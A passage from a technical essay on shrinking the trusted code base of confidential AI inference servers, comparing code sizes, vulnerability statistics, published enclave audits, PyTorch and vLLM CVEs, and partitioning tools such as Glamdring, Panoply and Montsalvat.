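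These closed parts don't require users to trust another company, because anyone who relies on NVIDIA's protected GPUs already trusts NVIDIA's hardware and signing keys. But they do add code that may contain mistakes, which independent reviewers can't find by reading the source. GPU libraries don't have to be closed, since AMD offers its equivalent software, ROCm and the matrix library hipBLASLt, under an open-source licence, though reviewers would still need time to read it.

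A hash of unreviewed code still commits the operator to particular versions, so when someone discovers a flaw in one version of PyTorch, a verifier can refuse to send keys to servers that run that version. This also works for closed-source files, but it gives no assurance about unreported flaws.

### Smaller inference programs

A company that wants a smaller TCB can start by replacing the serving program, vLLM, with Nano-vLLM, but this removes less than 2% of the 6.2 million lines. Nano-vLLM reimplements the main ideas of vLLM in about 1,200 lines, and Morph recommends it as something a person can read in an afternoon. But the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists PyTorch compilation among its features, so Python, PyTorch and the compiler all stay in the TCB.

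Nano-vLLM also does less than vLLM. It offers offline inference, which means processing a batch of prompts without a network service for customers. The speed comparison in LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025) used only Qwen3 models because of nano-vLLM's limitations.

Mini-SGLang, the program LMSYS was presenting, is closer to what the company needs. It has about 5,000 lines of Python and can serve customers online. LMSYS tested it by replaying 1,000 requests to a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Mintlify's *Mini-SGLang*, it depends on two collections of GPU routines, sgl-kernel and FlashInfer, which the 5,000 lines do not include. It has one security advantage, which is that a reviewer can read all of the serving code that handles customers' queries, but the libraries underneath are as large as before.

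Llama.cpp makes a bigger difference because it runs language models without Python or PyTorch. Debian counts 439 kLoC of C and C++ in build 8611, up from 305 kLoC in build 5882. These figures may be too low because Debian's package of an earlier build uses a separately packaged copy of ggml, the library that does llama.cpp's arithmetic.

With glibc and a library OS, an enclave running llama.cpp would contain about 1.8 million lines of code, less than a third of the PyTorch version. If the company compiled llama.cpp for musl instead, the total would be about 580,000 lines, and the library OS would make up 10% of it. At this size, the choice of C library affects the total more than the choice between a library OS and a wrapper.

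The company gives up flexibility in return, because llama.cpp can't load an arbitrary PyTorch model. Developers have to add support for each new model architecture in C++, and the company has to convert the weights to llama.cpp's file format, which it can do on its own machines before deployment. Llama.cpp also has no general training framework, and it is usually less efficient than vLLM at serving many customers at once.

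The savings are smaller on a GPU because llama.cpp still needs the guest kernel and NVIDIA's driver, closed libraries and firmware. The known total falls from 9.4 million lines to about 5 million, and the Linux kernel makes up 41% of the remaining lines.

Research prototypes have been far smaller than any of these programs, but they ran much smaller networks. *Privado* (2018) put the mathematical and neural-network libraries of Torch, PyTorch's predecessor, at about 30 kLoC, and cut this by roughly a third by including only the code each model needed. That leaves about 19 kLoC, the figure *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020) gives for Privado. The same paper gives 38 kLoC for another system, TF Trusted, but counts only the header files that the protected code includes, not the full libraries behind them. Its own system, Otak, has 1,300 lines in protected hardware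 because it does most of the computation cryptographically across two servers.

Even on very small devices, the numerical library is most of the code. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) reports a baseline of 34,865 trusted lines, nearly all of them from the CMSIS-NN library. The early objections to library OSes make more sense when the framework is this small. If Privado had combined all 30 kLoC of Torch with a 56 kLoC library OS, the library OS would have made up nearly two thirds of the total.

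## Recorded vulnerabilities and enclave audits

Line counts matter for security only if larger programs have more exploitable flaws. Engineers usually assume they do, and express this as a bug density. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) cite a 1997 estimate of six faults per thousand lines on average, with 0.5 to 1 in the best code, and a 2004 estimate of one to three. Heiser (2026) still uses one to three as a rule of thumb in *seL4*.

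At 0.5 to 3 faults per thousand lines, the 56,000 lines of Graphene's library OS and shield would contain 28 to 168 faults, and the 6.2 million known lines of a PyTorch enclave would contain 3,100 to 18,600. These counts include faults of every kind, many of which are useless to an attacker. They also depend on which lines we count. Biggs and colleagues expect about 13,000 bugs in Linux because they apply the lowest density to all 26 million lines of its source. At the same density, a compiled Ubuntu kernel, which has about two million lines, would contain about 1,000.

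### Program size and reported flaws

Jain, Tsai and Porter (2017), in *A Clairvoyant Approach to Evaluating Software (In)Security*, compared program size with reported vulnerabilities. They used the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public catalogue that gives each reported flaw an identifier. They chose 164 open-source programs whose first and last entries were at least five years apart. These programs had 5,975 reported flaws between them. Plotting flaws against lines of code on logarithmic scales, they fitted this line:

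log10(vulnerabilities) = 0.17 + 0.39 × log10(kLoC)

The slope of 0.39 means that ten times as much code is associated with about 2.5 times as many reported flaws. The formula predicts about 6 flaws for the partitioned version of Memcached, which has 42.8 kLoC in its TCB, and about 20 for the Graphene version, which has 746.7 kLoC. The Graphene version's TCB is 17 times as large but has only three times as many predicted flaws, whereas a constant bug density would give 17 times as many.

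The formula predicts poorly for any single program, because size accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between programs on this scale (R² = 24.66%). Jain and colleagues conclude that a difference in line counts within one or two orders of magnitude is not meaningful. The 17-fold gap between the two versions of Memcached is 1.2 orders of magnitude, so by their standard it is weak evidence of which version is safer.

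Their conclusion is slightly stronger than their data support. An R² of 24.66% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is very unlikely to arise by chance with 164 programs. Larger programs have more reported flaws on average, but we can't tell from the data which of two particular programs has more.

Tsai and Porter also wrote the Graphene-SGX paper, so they had a reason to want line counts to matter less. Their sample has two biases, which pull in opposite directions:

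- Reported flaws depend on how hard people look. Large programs are often popular ones that attract more researchers, which would make the slope too steep.
- A program needed several years of reports to enter the sample. Small programs in which nobody ever found a flaw are therefore missing, which would make the slope too flat.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that CVE data cover only programs that people have used or studied enough to report flaws in them.

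The formula's result also depends on whether the enclave's code is counted as one program or several. If we apply the formula separately to Memcached, Graphene and Intel's development kit and add the results, the Graphene version has about 30 predicted flaws instead of 20, and the partitioned version has 12 instead of 6. The ratio between the two versions falls from three to two and a half. Neither method is clearly right, because the study covered single applications and an enclave combines separately written packages.

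Subject to that caution, the formula predicts about 45 reported flaws for the PyTorch enclave, which has 6.2 million lines of code, and about 18 for the llama.cpp enclave, which has 580,000. Removing the library OS from the PyTorch enclave would lower the prediction by less than half a percent. If code size is any guide, the choice of inference program matters far more than the choice between a library OS and a wrapper.

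Other simple measures did no better than line counts. Jain and colleagues also tried cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a program, and again found only a weak correlation. The 6 Python programs in the sample did not appear safer than the 146 in C and C++. The 12 Java programs had fewer flaws, but the group is small. Combining measures works better. An earlier study of Firefox and the Red Hat Linux kernel, cited by Jain and colleagues, used code complexity, the frequency of changes and developer activity to predict 80% of the vulnerable files.

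Despite this weak evidence, systems researchers usually measure security by counting lines of code. In the proceedings of five leading conferences, Jain and colleagues found 384 papers that used line counts to argue that something was secure or insecure, 116 that used CVE reports and 31 that proved their systems correct.

### Critical flaws in Linux

A guest kernel is the largest single layer in a confidential VM, so its vulnerability record matters more than that of a library OS. Biggs and colleagues examined all 115 Linux flaws rated "critical" in the CVE database as of late 2017 and asked what each would have done in an operating system built on a microkernel. A microkernel keeps only a few basic mechanisms in the privileged part of the system and runs drivers, file systems and the network stack as separate processes, so a flaw in one of these processes gives an attacker only that process's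 access.

They imagined a security-critical application that uses the network, stored files and a display. Two of them classified each flaw independently, and the third decided when they disagreed. Three flaws lacked enough information, which left 112:

| Effect of the flaw on a microkernel system | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None on the application | 33 | 29% |
| None if the microkernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
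| Attacker can stop a service, such as networking | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can read or alter data through a service | 43 | 38% |
| Still critical | 5 | 4% |

So 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical, and 40% would disappear with a verified microkernel. Biggs and colleagues estimate the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points.

The company in our example cares mainly about keeping its inference server's weights secret, so 57% is a safer figure for it than 96%. The 96% includes the 38% that still let an attacker read or change data in a service that the application uses.

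Biggs and colleagues say their results confirm the argument for a small TCB, but they mostly tested separation. Their table roughly distinguishes the effects of size and separation. The 33 flaws in the first row are in services the application doesn't use. A small kernel without those services would remove these flaws too, even with everything in one memory space. The 62 flaws in the third and fourth rows are in services the application needs. Any kernel must contain such code somewhere, and the flaws become less severe only because the microkernel isolates it. A library OS could leave out unused services, but it can't isolate the needed ones in this way because it shares its memory with the application. The nearest equivalent is to divide the enclave into compartments.

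Their scenario also differs from a cloud server. They assume a bug-free application that trusts its services as little as possible, for example by encrypting everything it sends over the network, and they concede that most current applications would not meet this assumption. Three of their four worked examples involve hardware that a cloud VM does not need. These concern a driver for wireless peripherals, a memory fault on Nexus devices and a phone's touchscreen. The scoring also involves judgement. They describe one file-system flaw as only letting an attacker stop the service, but their full list also scores it as a threat to confidentiality and integrity.

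The paper also comes from the group that built seL4, the verified microkernel in the comparison, so its authors had an interest in the outcome. The exact percentages deserve less trust than the basic finding, which is still plausible because an attacker who controls an isolated driver has less access than one who controls a whole kernel.

### The cost of a proof

seL4 also gives some idea of how small code must be before a proof is practical. Heiser puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines. The first proof, that the C code does what its specification requires, covered 8,500 lines and took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script. He adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

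If specifications grow in proportion to code, the 20 kLoC that Shinde and colleagues hoped to verify in Panoply would take about 60 person-years, and the 57 kLoC of Gramine-TDX would take about 500. These estimates are crude, because splitting code into independent modules reduces the work and proof tools have improved. They still support Shinde and colleagues' view that verifying a thin wrapper is feasible but verifying a library OS is not. Verifying PyTorch or Linux is also far from feasible.

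Even seL4's proof has limits that matter for a model server. It applies to a single processor core, does not cover timing leaks, and assumes that the hardware works as specified. Small microkernels without a proof can still be insecure. Heiser notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernel systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

### Audits of enclave runtimes

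The CVE studies concern ordinary software. Researchers have also audited code written for enclaves, where the host may return anything.

In *A Tale of Two Worlds*, Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019) reviewed the source code of eight runtimes by hand, assuming that the applications running on them had no memory errors. A runtime is the layer that receives calls from the host, checks them and passes control to the application. Five of the runtimes were developer tools or library OSes for SGX, a sixth was a toolkit in the memory-safe language Rust, and two were research systems for other processors.

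All eight had new flaws. Van Bulck and colleagues report 35 in total, sorted into ten classes. The total counts each class once per runtime, so it understates the number of individual mistakes:

| Runtime | Type | Classes with new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Graphene-SGX | library OS | 7 |
| SGX-LKL | library OS | 6 |
| Microsoft Open Enclave | development kit | 5 |
| Google Asylo | development kit | 5 |
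| Sancus | research system for small devices | 5 |
| Keystone | research system for RISC-V | 3 |
| Intel SGX SDK | development kit | 2 |
| Fortanix Rust-EDP | Rust toolkit | 2 |

Three of the classes concern the state of the processor when control enters or leaves the enclave, such as settings that the host chose and the runtime failed to reset. The other seven concern data. Typically the runtime failed to check properly that a memory address from the host pointed outside the enclave, or trusted a length that the host reported. Such mistakes let a malicious host read or overwrite protected memory. Van Bulck and colleagues demonstrated this in several cases, including by extracting cryptographic keys. They reported the flaws to the developers, who acknowledged them, and the work led to five CVE entries. *Ramming Enclave Gates*, a Chaos Computer Club conference talk on the same line of work,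 reports more than 40 flaws in 11 classes after two years of research.

The two library OSes head the table, but this doesn't confirm the critics' case, because Van Bulck and colleagues looked only at the code on the path between the host and the application. They did not search glibc or the Linux code inside SGX-LKL, so their results can't show whether the bulk of a library OS is dangerous. The two library OSes may have done worse because they were younger research code, or because they handle more kinds of request. For instance, when SGX-LKL's runtime asked the host for memory or to write data, it passed on the host's answers without checking them. Neither request is among the seven calls that Priebe and colleagues describe, so the reviewed version evidently had a wider interface.

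Development kits avoid some of these mistakes by leaving work to application developers. Van Bulck and colleagues point out that a kit has few built-in calls to the host, while a library OS must check the answers to a large set of system calls. But a library OS's calls are fixed, so its developers can inspect each one for leaks, such as secrets left in the unused bytes of a data structure. With a kit, each application's developer defines the calls and has to find such leaks alone.

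### Audits of small enclaves

The applications built on these kits are the hand-picked, partitioned enclaves that advocates of a small TCB recommend. Cloosters, Rodler and Davi (2020) built *TeeRex*, a tool that analyses the compiled code of such enclaves using symbolic execution. It follows a program's possible paths with unknown values in place of real inputs and works out which inputs would lead to a dangerous state. The researchers then confirmed each finding by hand.

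They examined seven public enclaves and found exploitable flaws in six:

| Enclave | Ecalls | Exploitable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptics fingerprint driver | 2, one of which leads to 75 actions | yes |
| Intel's example for large-number arithmetic | 6 | yes |
| Signal's contact discovery | 7 | none found |
| Encrypted-connection client in a Rust kit | 8 | yes |
| WolfSSL's example enclave | 22 | yes |
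| Goodix fingerprint driver | 56 | yes |
| TaLoS, for encrypted web connections | 207 | yes |

In all six cases, Cloosters and colleagues could control what the processor executed inside the enclave. All the affected developers acknowledged the findings, and all but one developed fixes.

Six out of seven is not an estimate for enclaves in general, because the researchers tested what they could find. Companies rarely publish enclaves that run in the cloud, and at least two of the seven were demonstrations rather than products. *SGXFuzz* (Cloosters, Willbold and colleagues, 2022), a larger study by some of the same researchers, also found flaws. It tested 30 open- and closed-source enclaves by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures, and found 79 new bugs and vulnerabilities. According to Paluno, a software institute at the University of Duisburg-Essen,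 all the fingerprint drivers and cryptocurrency wallets in the study had flaws.

These studies probably also missed some flaws. *SGXFuzz* notes that TeeRex could analyse only parts of an enclave because symbolic execution suffers from path explosion, where the number of possible paths grows too fast to follow. The absence of reported flaws in Signal's enclave is therefore weaker evidence than the flaws found in the others.

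### Size or interface

Neither audit measured the size of the code it examined, so their results can't statistically isolate the effect of size. The mistakes they found were at the boundary with the host, and several of the fixes barely changed the amount of code. Intel's example enclave had accepted numbers in a form that contained memory addresses, and Intel changed it to accept them as text. The Rust client had given the host a memory address to identify each connection, and its developers replaced the address with an arbitrary identifier that the enclave looks up in its own table.

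The number of calls is also a poor guide to vulnerability, and the kind of data they carry seems to matter more. Intel's example had six ecalls and was flawed, while Signal's had seven and appeared to have no flaws. Cloosters and colleagues attribute Signal's better result to its small, simple interface. Five of the six flawed enclaves accepted data structures containing memory addresses, which the automatic checks in Intel's kit did not examine. This fits Priebe and colleagues' ranking of parameters by how hard they are to protect.

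Many of the flaws came from moving existing code behind a new enclave boundary. WolfSSL's example and TaLoS each exposed much of an existing encryption library as ecalls. The libraries' designers had assumed that callers were honest, which was reasonable when caller and library belonged to the same program, but partitioning let untrusted code make these calls. The partitioned Memcached has a unique boundary, and although Glamdring generates checks for it, no outside community will review it.

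All programs that run on a library OS such as Graphene-SGX share its boundary code, so a flaw there exposes all of them, but an audit or fix also helps all of them. For a company without specialists in enclave security, a shared boundary that several groups have audited is probably safer than a smaller enclave with its own boundary. A company that can design a very simple interface and have it reviewed may do better with partitioning.

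Safe languages reduce the problem but don't remove it. Rust prevents most memory errors within a program, and Fortanix's toolkit had fewer kinds of flaw than most. But Rust's guarantees hold only if the code that checks addresses from the host is correct, and Van Bulck and colleagues found an arithmetic error in that code.

Enclaves are meant to shut out the host's owner, and this protection seemed not to depend on code size. All of these boundary flaws help the host, so they break that protection in small enclaves as well as large ones.

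### Flaws in PyTorch and vLLM

Customers and model files can attack the server from another direction. Five flaws from 2025 and early 2026 show the range:

| Identifier | What the attacker supplies | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | a model file | PyTorch 2.6.0 |
| CVE-2025-32444 | messages on a link between servers | vLLM 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2025-66448 | a model's configuration | vLLM 0.11.1 |
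| CVE-2025-62164 | a query that contains a tensor | vLLM 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22778 | a query with an image or video | vLLM 0.14.1 |

The first two vulnerabilities involve pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions to call functions, so opening one from a stranger can run the stranger's code. PyTorch has traditionally saved models this way, and it later added a restricted mode that was supposed to load only weights. CVE-2025-32434 allowed a file to run code even in that mode. CVE-2025-32444 affected servers that used an optional component called Mooncake to exchange data with one another, because they accepted pickled messages on unprotected network connections.

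With CVE-2025-66448, a model's configuration could make vLLM fetch and run Python code from elsewhere, even if the operator had forbidden this. Customers could reach the last two flaws. In the first, a vLLM endpoint accepted tensors in place of text without validating them sufficiently, so a malformed tensor could corrupt memory and possibly run code. In the second, an error message revealed a memory address, which could be combined with a flaw in an image decoder that vLLM uses through another library.

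An enclave would not have contained any of these attacks once the attacker's data reached the flawed code. The attacker's code would then have run in the same process as the weights, on a genuine processor with a valid attestation. But an enclave affects who can deliver the data. If the company puts its own model in an encrypted and authenticated disk image, the host can't swap in a malicious file or configuration. The company is still exposed if it starts from a model someone else published. Formats such as safetensors, which store numbers and no code, remove much of that risk.

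The link between servers is a worse case because the host controls the network. With CVE-2025-32444, an administrator with access to the connection could have run code inside a confidential VM without breaking the hardware's protection. Encrypting and authenticating all traffic between the servers, as SGX-LKL does with its VPN, would have blocked this.

Queries are harder to deal with because the server has to accept them. An administrator at the cloud provider can sign up as a customer and exploit any flaw that other customers can. The administrator is also better placed to use such a flaw. An ordinary attacker has to get many gigabytes of weights past the company's network monitoring, while the administrator can have the compromised server write them to unprotected memory on the host.

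All five flaws were in code that loads files, decodes media or connects servers, not in a library OS or a C library. An inference program needs this code more for convenience than for arithmetic. Switching off unused features would have prevented several of the flaws without removing any PyTorch code. A much smaller serving program could also help if it left these features out.

### AI systems that search for flaws

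Searching a large codebase for flaws used to require scarce experts, which is one reason a TCB of millions of lines seemed impossible to review, but AI systems can now do some of this work. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser within two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic has an interest in such results, but Mozilla confirmed the flaws, and Firefox is very large and unusually well tested.

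The company that runs the inference server could have an AI system search for flaws in exactly the versions that the attested hash covers. It can repeat the search with each new AI model and stop sending keys to any version found to be flawed. A search can't replace verification, because it doesn't prove that no flaws remain, but it makes a large TCB less opaque.

Attackers can search the same open-source code, and they need only one usable flaw. The company's published fixes also help them by showing where the flaws were. For an ordinary server, the remedy is to update quickly. That is not enough for an enclave, because the host decides when it runs. A malicious host could suspend an enclave that already holds the weights, wait until someone publishes a flaw in its software, and then resume it and attack. Refusing keys to old versions does not prevent this, because the old enclave received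 its key before anyone knew about the flaw.

Easier searching may also change the relationship that Jain and colleagues measured. In their data, reported flaws rose much more slowly than code size, possibly in part because people examined only some of the code closely. If AI systems examine all of it, they may find flaws in libraries that nobody had thought worth searching. The number of known flaws could then move closer to the number expected from a constant bug density, and TCB size would matter more than the record up to 2017 suggests.

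## Experiments in splitting ordinary programs

A developer can keep flawed code away from a secret by leaving that code outside the enclave. An attacker who exploits the code gains only the access a malicious host already has. How much code the developer can leave out depends on how much of the program handles the secret. Researchers have measured this by splitting real databases, web servers and encryption libraries.

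### How Glamdring splits a C program

Lind and colleagues wanted to find the smallest part of an existing C program that must be inside an enclave to protect chosen data. Their tool, Glamdring, works in six steps:

1. The developer marks the variables through which secret data enters the program and those through which it leaves. In Memcached, the secrets are the clients' commands and the keys and values in them. Two marks were enough, one on the incoming command and one on the buffer for the reply.
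2. To protect confidentiality, Glamdring follows the data forward. It builds a graph that links each statement of the program to the statements that depend on it, and collects everything the incoming secret can influence.
3. To protect integrity, it traces the links backward from the marked outputs and collects everything that can influence them.
4. It places every function that contains at least one collected statement inside the enclave, along with the memory and global variables that those statements use.
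5. It measures how often a typical workload crosses the boundary, and moves some more functions inside to save crossings.
6. It generates the ecalls and ocalls, the code that encrypts and decrypts the marked data, and checks on the values that cross the boundary.

The position of the marks affects the size of the enclave. In Memcached, marking the call that reads from the network would make all network data secret, so Lind and colleagues put the first mark on the command after the networking code has passed it on. This is safe only because the client encrypts the command before sending it, so the client software has to change too.

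C programs refer to data by memory address, and no analysis can always work out which data an address refers to. When Glamdring's analysis is uncertain, it assumes that a function might touch the secret and puts that function inside the enclave. This makes the enclave larger than necessary but doesn't expose the secret.

The checks in the last step are necessary because the analysis describes the program as its developers wrote it, while the host can change anything outside the enclave. In an example from Lind and colleagues, a function in the enclave copies data to memory that the host can read. If the debugging variable dump_flag is 1, the function copies the secret unchanged. Otherwise it first converts the secret into a form that is safe to release.

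The source code sets dump_flag to 0, so the analysis treats the dangerous branch as unreachable and leaves the variable outside the enclave. A malicious host could then set the variable to 1 and receive the secret. Glamdring prevents this by making the enclave function check that dump_flag is 0. It adds similar checks for the analysis's other assumptions about outside data, including which block of memory an address may point to.

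### How much code ended up inside

Lind and colleagues applied Glamdring to three programs:

| Program | Total lines | Lines inside | Functions inside | Ecalls | Ocalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memcached | 31,100 | 40% | 42% | 41 | 146 |
| LibreSSL, an encryption library | 176,600 | 22% | 17% | 171 | 613 |
| Digital Bitbox, a bitcoin wallet | 23,300 | 38% | 42% | 114 | 51 |

The figure for Memcached looks better than it is, because the total includes libevent, a general-purpose networking library with 17,300 lines. Of Memcached's own functions, 87% ended up in the enclave, compared with 14% of libevent's. Memcached exists to store and retrieve the secret data, so nearly all of it handles that data. Putting all of Memcached inside and all of libevent outside would have meant 13,800 lines in the enclave, only a tenth more than the 12,474 that Glamdring chose. (That simple split would not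 have been quite enough, since Glamdring classed 57 of libevent's functions as sensitive.)

The other two programs show the same pattern. About half of Digital Bitbox's own functions went inside the enclave, but only 30% of the functions in the library it uses to read structured text. In LibreSSL, 54% of the functions in the command-line programs went inside, compared with 14% of those in the main cryptographic library. Most of the saving therefore came from general-purpose libraries, because the program needs only part of them to handle its secret.

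LibreSSL had the smallest share of its code inside the enclave because the experiment protected a single secret. Lind and colleagues used the library as a certificate authority, which signs certificates that confirm the identity of websites, and marked only the authority's private key as secret. The enclave needed the random number generator, the arithmetic for signatures and the code that stores certificates. The code for encrypted connections and for unrelated ciphers stayed outside.

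That single mark keeps the key secret, but it doesn't ensure that the certificate comes from an authorised person. A malicious host could apparently submit a certificate of its choice and have the enclave sign it. Preventing this would take further marks or checks, which would probably bring more code into the enclave.

Jain and colleagues fitted a formula to public vulnerability records. It predicts about 30% fewer reported flaws in a program cut to 40% of its size, and about 45% fewer in one cut to 22%. These figures are averages with a wide scatter, and they don't account for the development kit that every Glamdring enclave also contains.

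### More calls across the boundary

Splitting widens the host interface. LibreSSL's enclave has 784 ecalls and ocalls, compared with the 28 calls that Graphene-SGX uses for any program. The three split programs have 1,136 in total, and each program's application-specific calls need their own review.

Lind and colleagues reply that the number of calls matters less when an analysis has chosen the boundary. Everything that can reveal or alter the secret is already inside the enclave, so they describe it as immune by construction to false values from the host. Code outside the enclave can also make system calls directly, which removes some of the calls that a library OS or thin wrapper would have to check. Some calls are also less dangerous than others. About half of LibreSSL's ocalls only give access to global variables.

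Lind and colleagues' argument holds for the boundary the analysis finds, but Glamdring doesn't keep to that boundary everywhere. More than half of Memcached's ocalls (calls out of the enclave) go to C library functions on the host. Lind and colleagues acknowledge that such calls violate the boundary, and they rely on checks of the returned values, which can't catch a false but plausible value.

The argument also holds only if the code inside the enclave has no memory errors. If an enclave function writes past the end of a buffer, the host may be able to trigger the error through an ecall, however well the functions were chosen through analysis. Lind and colleagues accept that such flaws can remain, but argue that existing tools can find them more easily in a smaller enclave.

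Shinde and colleagues go further in defence of wide interfaces, arguing that an operating system can carry out the same attacks through a narrow one, so a library OS gains no security from having fewer calls. Priebe and colleagues' count is evidence against this, since Panoply accepts many more hard-to-check values from the host than Graphene-SGX does. A narrow interface reduces the number of values someone has to check, though it doesn't remove every attack.

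### Speed

Each crossing also takes about 8,000 processor cycles, similar to switching between two processes, according to *Trusted Execution, and the Impact of Security on Performance*, by Brenner, Behlendorf and Kapitza (2018).

Moving a few functions into the enclave can avoid many crossings. In Memcached, moving one function inside cut the ocalls for a read request from 18 to 2, and for a write request from 34 to 2. In Digital Bitbox, moving four functions cut the entries into the enclave for signing a transaction from 6,937 to 4. Across the three programs, such moves made the split versions between 1.6 and 4 times faster. Under the principle of least privilege, these functions would stay outside, but moving them inside adds very little code for the time it saves.

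LibreSSL still entered the enclave 6,617 times for each signature. One arithmetic routine accounted for 95% of its enclave crossings. The library signed 36 certificates a second on each processor core, down from 63 without an enclave.

Lind and colleagues compared several versions of Memcached on the same machine:

| Version | Requests per second |
|---|---|
| Without an enclave | 530,000–600,000 |
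| Whole program on SCONE | 270,000–330,000 |
| Split by Glamdring | 160,000 |
| Whole program on Graphene | 65,000–95,000 |

The smallest enclave was therefore faster than the library OS but slower than the thin wrapper. SCONE avoids crossings by keeping its threads inside the enclave and having threads outside it make the system calls. When clients combined several read requests into one, the split version reached more than 210,000 requests a second.

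The comparison with SCONE is not quite fair to Glamdring, because Lind and colleagues ran SCONE without network encryption, while the split version decrypted requests and encrypted replies in the enclave. Their line count for SCONE, however, includes the encryption program, so the size and speed figures describe different configurations. The test also stored only 1,000 values of one kilobyte each, so it is weak evidence about a server with gigabytes of data, where the limited protected memory of early SGX processors would matter more than enclave crossings.

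### Several enclaves for one program

Glamdring puts all the sensitive code in one enclave, where any part can read any secret. Panoply lets a developer divide a program among several small enclaves, which Shinde and colleagues call microns. The developer marks functions in the source code to assign them to enclaves, and Panoply generates the enclaves and the code that connects them.

Shinde and colleagues split one of their test programs, the web server H2O, into two enclaves, one for operations with the private key and one for the rest of the server. This can limit the damage from a flaw like Heartbleed, which researchers disclosed in 2014. Heartbleed was a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let outsiders read a web server's memory, including its private key. Putting the whole server into one enclave would not have helped, because the flawed code would still have shared memory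 with the key. With the split, a similar flaw in the second enclave could leak customers' data but could not directly expose the key.

Communication between enclaves creates a new problem because every message passes through the host, which can drop or replay messages despite memory encryption. Shinde and colleagues give the example of FreeTDS, a database client that asks a separate enclave to check a database server's certificate. FreeTDS must first send a message to register the function that performs the check. If the host silently drops this message, the check never runs, and FreeTDS may accept a forged certificate. The host could also replay an old answer saying that a certificate was valid.

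Panoply therefore treats calls between enclaves as messages on a hostile network. It encrypts and authenticates each message and gives it a consecutive number. The receiving enclave checks the sender's identity and the number, carries out the call and returns an acknowledgement. If the acknowledgement is missing or wrong, the sending enclave stops. The host can still halt the program, but it can't reorder calls unnoticed.

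Dividing the four programs that Shinde and colleagues tested took an average of 905 changed lines per program. Tor, an anonymous communication network, raised the average with 2,685 lines, while the others needed between 154 and 473. A library OS can run programs without these changes, but Shinde and colleagues could not get three of the four to run on the version of Graphene-SGX available at the time.

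Panoply's average overhead of 24% is measured against the time needed to create and destroy empty enclaves, which took up most of these short tests. The results for H2O are therefore more useful for judging a server that runs for weeks. Each second, H2O served 66,000 pages of 200 bytes, compared with 95,000 without enclaves. For pages of six kilobytes, the rate fell from 48,000 to 13,000 because copying data across the enclave boundary took longer.

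These splits isolated parts of a program from one another but did not make the trusted code small. Including the application and its libraries, the enclaves held 276 to 456 kLoC per program. Panoply's own layer made up only 4% to 8% of this. Its small size helps someone verifying the layer, but a reviewer of the whole program must still read hundreds of thousands of lines.

Dividing a program further soon becomes impractical. In *Securing Application with Software Partitioning*, Atamli-Reineh and Martin (2017) considered four ways of splitting OpenSSL, ranging from one enclave for the whole library to a separate enclave for every secret of every user. They judged the finest split very complex, because each pair of communicating enclaves needs a secure channel and much of the code has to be duplicated. Ten enclaves that all communicate with one another would need 45 channels. Their fourth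 scheme uses fewer enclaves than the finest split.

Brenner and colleagues describe a simpler division, with one small enclave for each client connection. If a client exploits a flaw in its enclave, only that client's data is exposed. But enclaves can't share memory for common code such as the encryption library, so each needs its own copy. With many clients, the copies no longer fit in SGX's protected memory, which was limited to 128 megabytes at the time. On an inference server, this design would separate customers' queries from one another but would not isolate the weights, because every enclave would need them.

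### Splitting Java programs by class

Yuhala, Schiavoni and colleagues (2023), in *Montsalvat*, rely more on the developer and less on program analysis. Their tool works on Java programs, in which programmers group data and the functions that use it into classes. The developer marks each class as trusted or untrusted, or leaves it unmarked if both sides may use it. Yuhala and colleagues consider this more intuitive than marking single variables or functions, and it avoids a resource-intensive analysis of where secrets flow.

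Montsalvat then builds one program for the enclave and another for the outside. When code on one side uses an object on the other, it calls a stand-in that passes the request across the boundary. Java automatically deletes objects the program no longer needs, so a helper on each side checks regularly, for instance every second, which stand-ins have been deleted and releases the matching objects on the other side.

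The example in the paper shows the weakness of this approach. The class for bank accounts is trusted, while the class for persons and the main program are untrusted. The untrusted code supplies each account's opening balance and the amount of every transfer. The host can therefore calculate the balances without reading the enclave's memory, and it can call the account's update function with any amount. The example is an illustration, and a real bank would design the program differently, but Montsalvat accepts the program without a warning. Glamdring's backward trace would have found that the transfer code affects the balance if the developer had marked the balance as an output to protect.

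Yuhala and colleagues reduce this risk by assuming that outside code can reach a trusted object's data only through its public functions. They suggest that developers add encryption in those functions. Developers still have to notice which functions reveal a secret.

Some splits saved a lot of time. Yuhala and colleagues tested a program that writes to and reads from PalDB, a data store developed at LinkedIn. With the reading code in the enclave and the writing code outside, the program ran 2.5 times as fast as the unsplit version in an enclave. The opposite split was only 4% faster than the unsplit version, because writing from inside the enclave requires many ocalls. Splitting GraphChi, which analyses large networks, made it about 1.2 times as fast.

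The paper's headline speedup of 6.6 times for PalDB compares the split program with one running on a complete Java virtual machine on SCONE. Much of this gain comes from removing the virtual machine. Montsalvat compiles Java into machine code in advance, which alone made the unsplit program 2.6 times as fast as the SCONE version.

These tests provide little evidence about security. In the fast version of PalDB, the code that writes the stored data runs outside the enclave, so the host can read the data unless it was encrypted beforehand. In GraphChi, the untrusted part receives the whole network and divides it into pieces for the enclave. The enclave then ranks the nodes with PageRank, a public algorithm, so the host could calculate the ranking itself. Yuhala and colleagues also don't report how many lines of code the splits kept out of the enclave.

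Splitting can instead make a program much slower if it often crosses the enclave boundary. Calling a simple function through a stand-in took 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as calling it directly, and passing it a list of strings made the call another three to ten times slower. The penalty matters less for functions that do a lot of work in each call. Montsalvat, though built to split programs, also lets developers run a program unsplit when most of its classes handle sensitive data.

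### Letting a solver choose the split

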